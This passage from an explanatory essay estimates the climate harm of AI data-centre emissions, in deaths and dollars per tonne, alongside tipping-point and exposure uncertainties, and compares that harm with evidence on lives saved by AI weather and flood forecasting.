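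A second doubt is that if Scarborough had never opened, its customers might have bought some of the same gas from Qatar or Texas, yet Abram and colleagues count all 876 million tonnes. If other producers would have supplied half, the project causes half the harm they estimate. Similarly, cancelling a single data centre might avoid almost no emissions, because AI chips are so scarce that another company would probably buy them and run them elsewhere. This reasoning doesn't apply to the AI industry as a whole, because no second industry is waiting to buy all the chips.

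Most of Scarborough's emissions come from customers burning its gas. If a power plant burns that gas to supply a data centre, the same tonnes appear in the totals for the gas field, the power plant and the data centre. Each total can be correct for a different question, but adding them would count the same emissions, and the deaths attributed to them, three times.

Harm at any one place may not rise smoothly with warming either. A flood wall keeps out all the water until the water reaches the top, so a tiny rise in sea level does nothing in almost every year but very rarely causes a flood. Suppose a wall is 4 m high, and in any year there is a 0.1% chance that the highest water peaks within the last centimetre below the top. Raising the sea by 0.13 mm then adds a 0.0013% chance each year that water comes over. If that flood would cost $1 billion, the expected cost of the rise is $13,000 a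 year. Thousands of walls, roofs and hospital wards fail at different points, so the average harm across all of them rises fairly smoothly.

Whether a project's emissions count as "small" also depends on the year. Scarborough's emissions inside Australia are 1.6% of the country's fossil carbon dioxide emissions today, but they will be about half of what Australia can emit in 2049 if it keeps to its legislated targets.

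### Deaths and dollars per tonne

Dividing Abram and colleagues' results by 876 million tonnes of carbon dioxide gives about 0.55 European heat deaths per million tonnes (range 0.1 to 1.5). After subtracting the cold deaths avoided, the net figure is 0.13 (range −0.18 to 0.97). The table applies these rates to the cases from the section on warming.

| Case | Carbon dioxide (million tonnes) | Heat deaths in Europe by 2100 | Net deaths in Europe by 2100 |
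|---|---|---|---|
| Coal plant, five extra years | 20 | 11 (2 to 30) | 3 (−4 to 19) |
| New gas plant, 30 years | 57 | 31 (6 to 86) | 8 (−10 to 55) |
| 100 million tonnes a year for ten years | 1,000 | 550 (100 to 1,500) | 130 (−180 to 970) |
| All data centres, 2026–2035 | 2,700 | 1,500 (270 to 4,100) | 360 (−500 to 2,600) |

A worldwide figure is rougher. Barnes and colleagues cite an estimate that heatwaves killed 178,000 people in 2023, and that climate change caused 54% of those deaths, or about 97,000. At 1.4°C of warming, that is roughly 70,000 deaths a year per degree. A million tonnes of carbon dioxide would cause about 0.03 deaths a year, or 2.3 in total by 2100, and the data centres' 2.7 billion tonnes would cause about 6,000. This calculation ignores cold deaths, population growth and adaptation, and it relies on data from 2023, an unusually hot year. The result could easily be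 wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

Dollar estimates of damage include lost crops, ruined buildings and lower productivity as well as deaths. They differ by more than a factor of ten. Ye and colleagues used a climate-economy model to estimate damage of $61 to $84 per tonne emitted, at which the data centres' emissions over the decade would do $165 to $230 billion of damage. The Union of Concerned Scientists estimates $1.5 trillion of damage from growth in American data centres alone, which implies roughly $800 to $1,200 a tonne if the added emissions rise steadily to between 229 and 342 million tonnes in 2035.

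This gap exists almost entirely because economists disagree about how badly heat slows economic growth and how much weight to give people who will live a century from now, not because of data centres. The choice of damage estimate therefore affects the final figure more than most of the uncertainty about power plants does.

### Tipping points

A tipping point is a level of warming beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly, or keeps changing even if warming stops. Ice sheets, the Amazon forest and frozen Arctic soils are usually listed as parts that may have one. Coral reefs may already be close to theirs. The Great Barrier Reef has had six mass bleachings in ten years, and Abram and colleagues expect bleaching to happen every summer soon.

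The cost of a small amount of extra warming is hard to estimate because nobody knows at what temperatures tipping points lie. Suppose that crossing one would cost $50 trillion, and that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1.5°C and 3.5°C. An extra 0.001°C then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of crossing it, so the expected cost is $25 billion. If the range is 1.5°C to 2°C, the chance is 1 in 500 and the expected cost is $100 billion. If the range extends to 6.5°C, the expected cost is $10 billion. All three ranges are defensible, but the highest estimate is ten times the lowest.

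The calculation also assumes that the extra warming determines whether the world crosses a tipping point. If warming would pass that point by half a degree anyway, the data centres only bring the crossing forward by about two weeks. They matter a lot only if warming would otherwise have stopped just short. The expected damage is therefore higher if countries are cutting emissions hard and trying to stop warming near 1.7°C or 2°C than if the world is heading for 4°C.

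The losses are also hard to value because an ice sheet might take centuries to collapse. A $50 trillion loss 200 years from now is equivalent to $6.8 trillion today if economists discount the future by 1% a year, and to less than $1 trillion if they discount it by 2%.

### People and buildings in the way

Disaster losses would have risen even in a stable climate, because people have built more in dangerous places and what they have built is worth more. Suppose a flood in 1990 reached 1,000 houses worth $200,000 each and did damage equal to a quarter of their value, or $50 million. By 2030 the same floodplain has 3,000 houses worth $400,000 each. An identical flood would do $300 million of damage, six times as much. Rising losses alone are therefore poor evidence of climate change, and researchers have to adjust for this growth before they look for a trend.

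The adjustment can also mislead. If the town had built better drains in the meantime, losses would have grown less than sixfold, and a researcher who didn't know about the drains might conclude that floods had become milder.

Europeans are becoming more vulnerable to heat as the population ages and more people move to cities, which hold heat at night. But people also get used to heat and prepare for it, so places that rarely get extreme heat have fewer ways of coping with it. Barnes and colleagues estimated that the 2026 heatwaves caused as many deaths per million people in the Midlands and south-west of England as in London and the south-east, although the south-east is usually hotter.

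Preparation can change death tolls far more than a thousandth of a degree of warming does. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Cyclone Sidr, which was stronger, killed about 3,400 there in 2007, after volunteers had spread warnings and many families had moved into concrete shelters. Cooling can also protect people from heat, as long as the power stays on.

### What AI forecasts and warnings have been shown to do

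AI has improved weather forecasting. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023) that their model, GraphCast, beat the best conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures, such as temperature or wind at a given height and number of days ahead. It also predicted the paths of tropical cyclones more accurately. GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute, while the conventional method needs a supercomputer.

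The gains from AI forecasting are less certain for the deadliest weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that the leading AI models of the time did worse than the conventional forecast on record heat, cold and wind, and tended to underestimate the extremes. This makes sense because AI models learn from past weather, which by definition doesn't include anything as extreme as a new record. Newer models may do better.

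The best evidence on floods comes from rivers without gauges, which are common in poor countries. Nearing, Cohen and colleagues at Google (2024) found in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* that their AI system predicted extreme floods in these rivers five days ahead about as reliably as the leading global system could detect them on the day. That is enough time to move people, animals and food.

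None of these studies measured lives saved, and a forecast saves lives only if a warning reaches people who can act on it. The World Meteorological Organization reports that death rates from disasters are about six times as high in countries with poor early-warning systems as in countries with good ones. Countries with good warnings are also richer and have better hospitals, so warnings can't explain the whole difference. Forecasters predicted the European heatwave of June 2026. France issued red alerts covering about 39 million people, and Britain issued rare red warnings for three days in a row. Barnes and colleagues estimate that more than 2,000 people in England and Wales still died.

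If better forecasts and warnings cut heat deaths by only 1% in a summer like 2022, they would save about 600 people in Europe, more than the net 360 deaths that ten years of data-centre emissions would cause there by 2100. But as with most of AI's energy savings, the world could have these forecasts without most of the new data centres. Google, for example, trained its GraphCast weather model in about four weeks on 32 chips.
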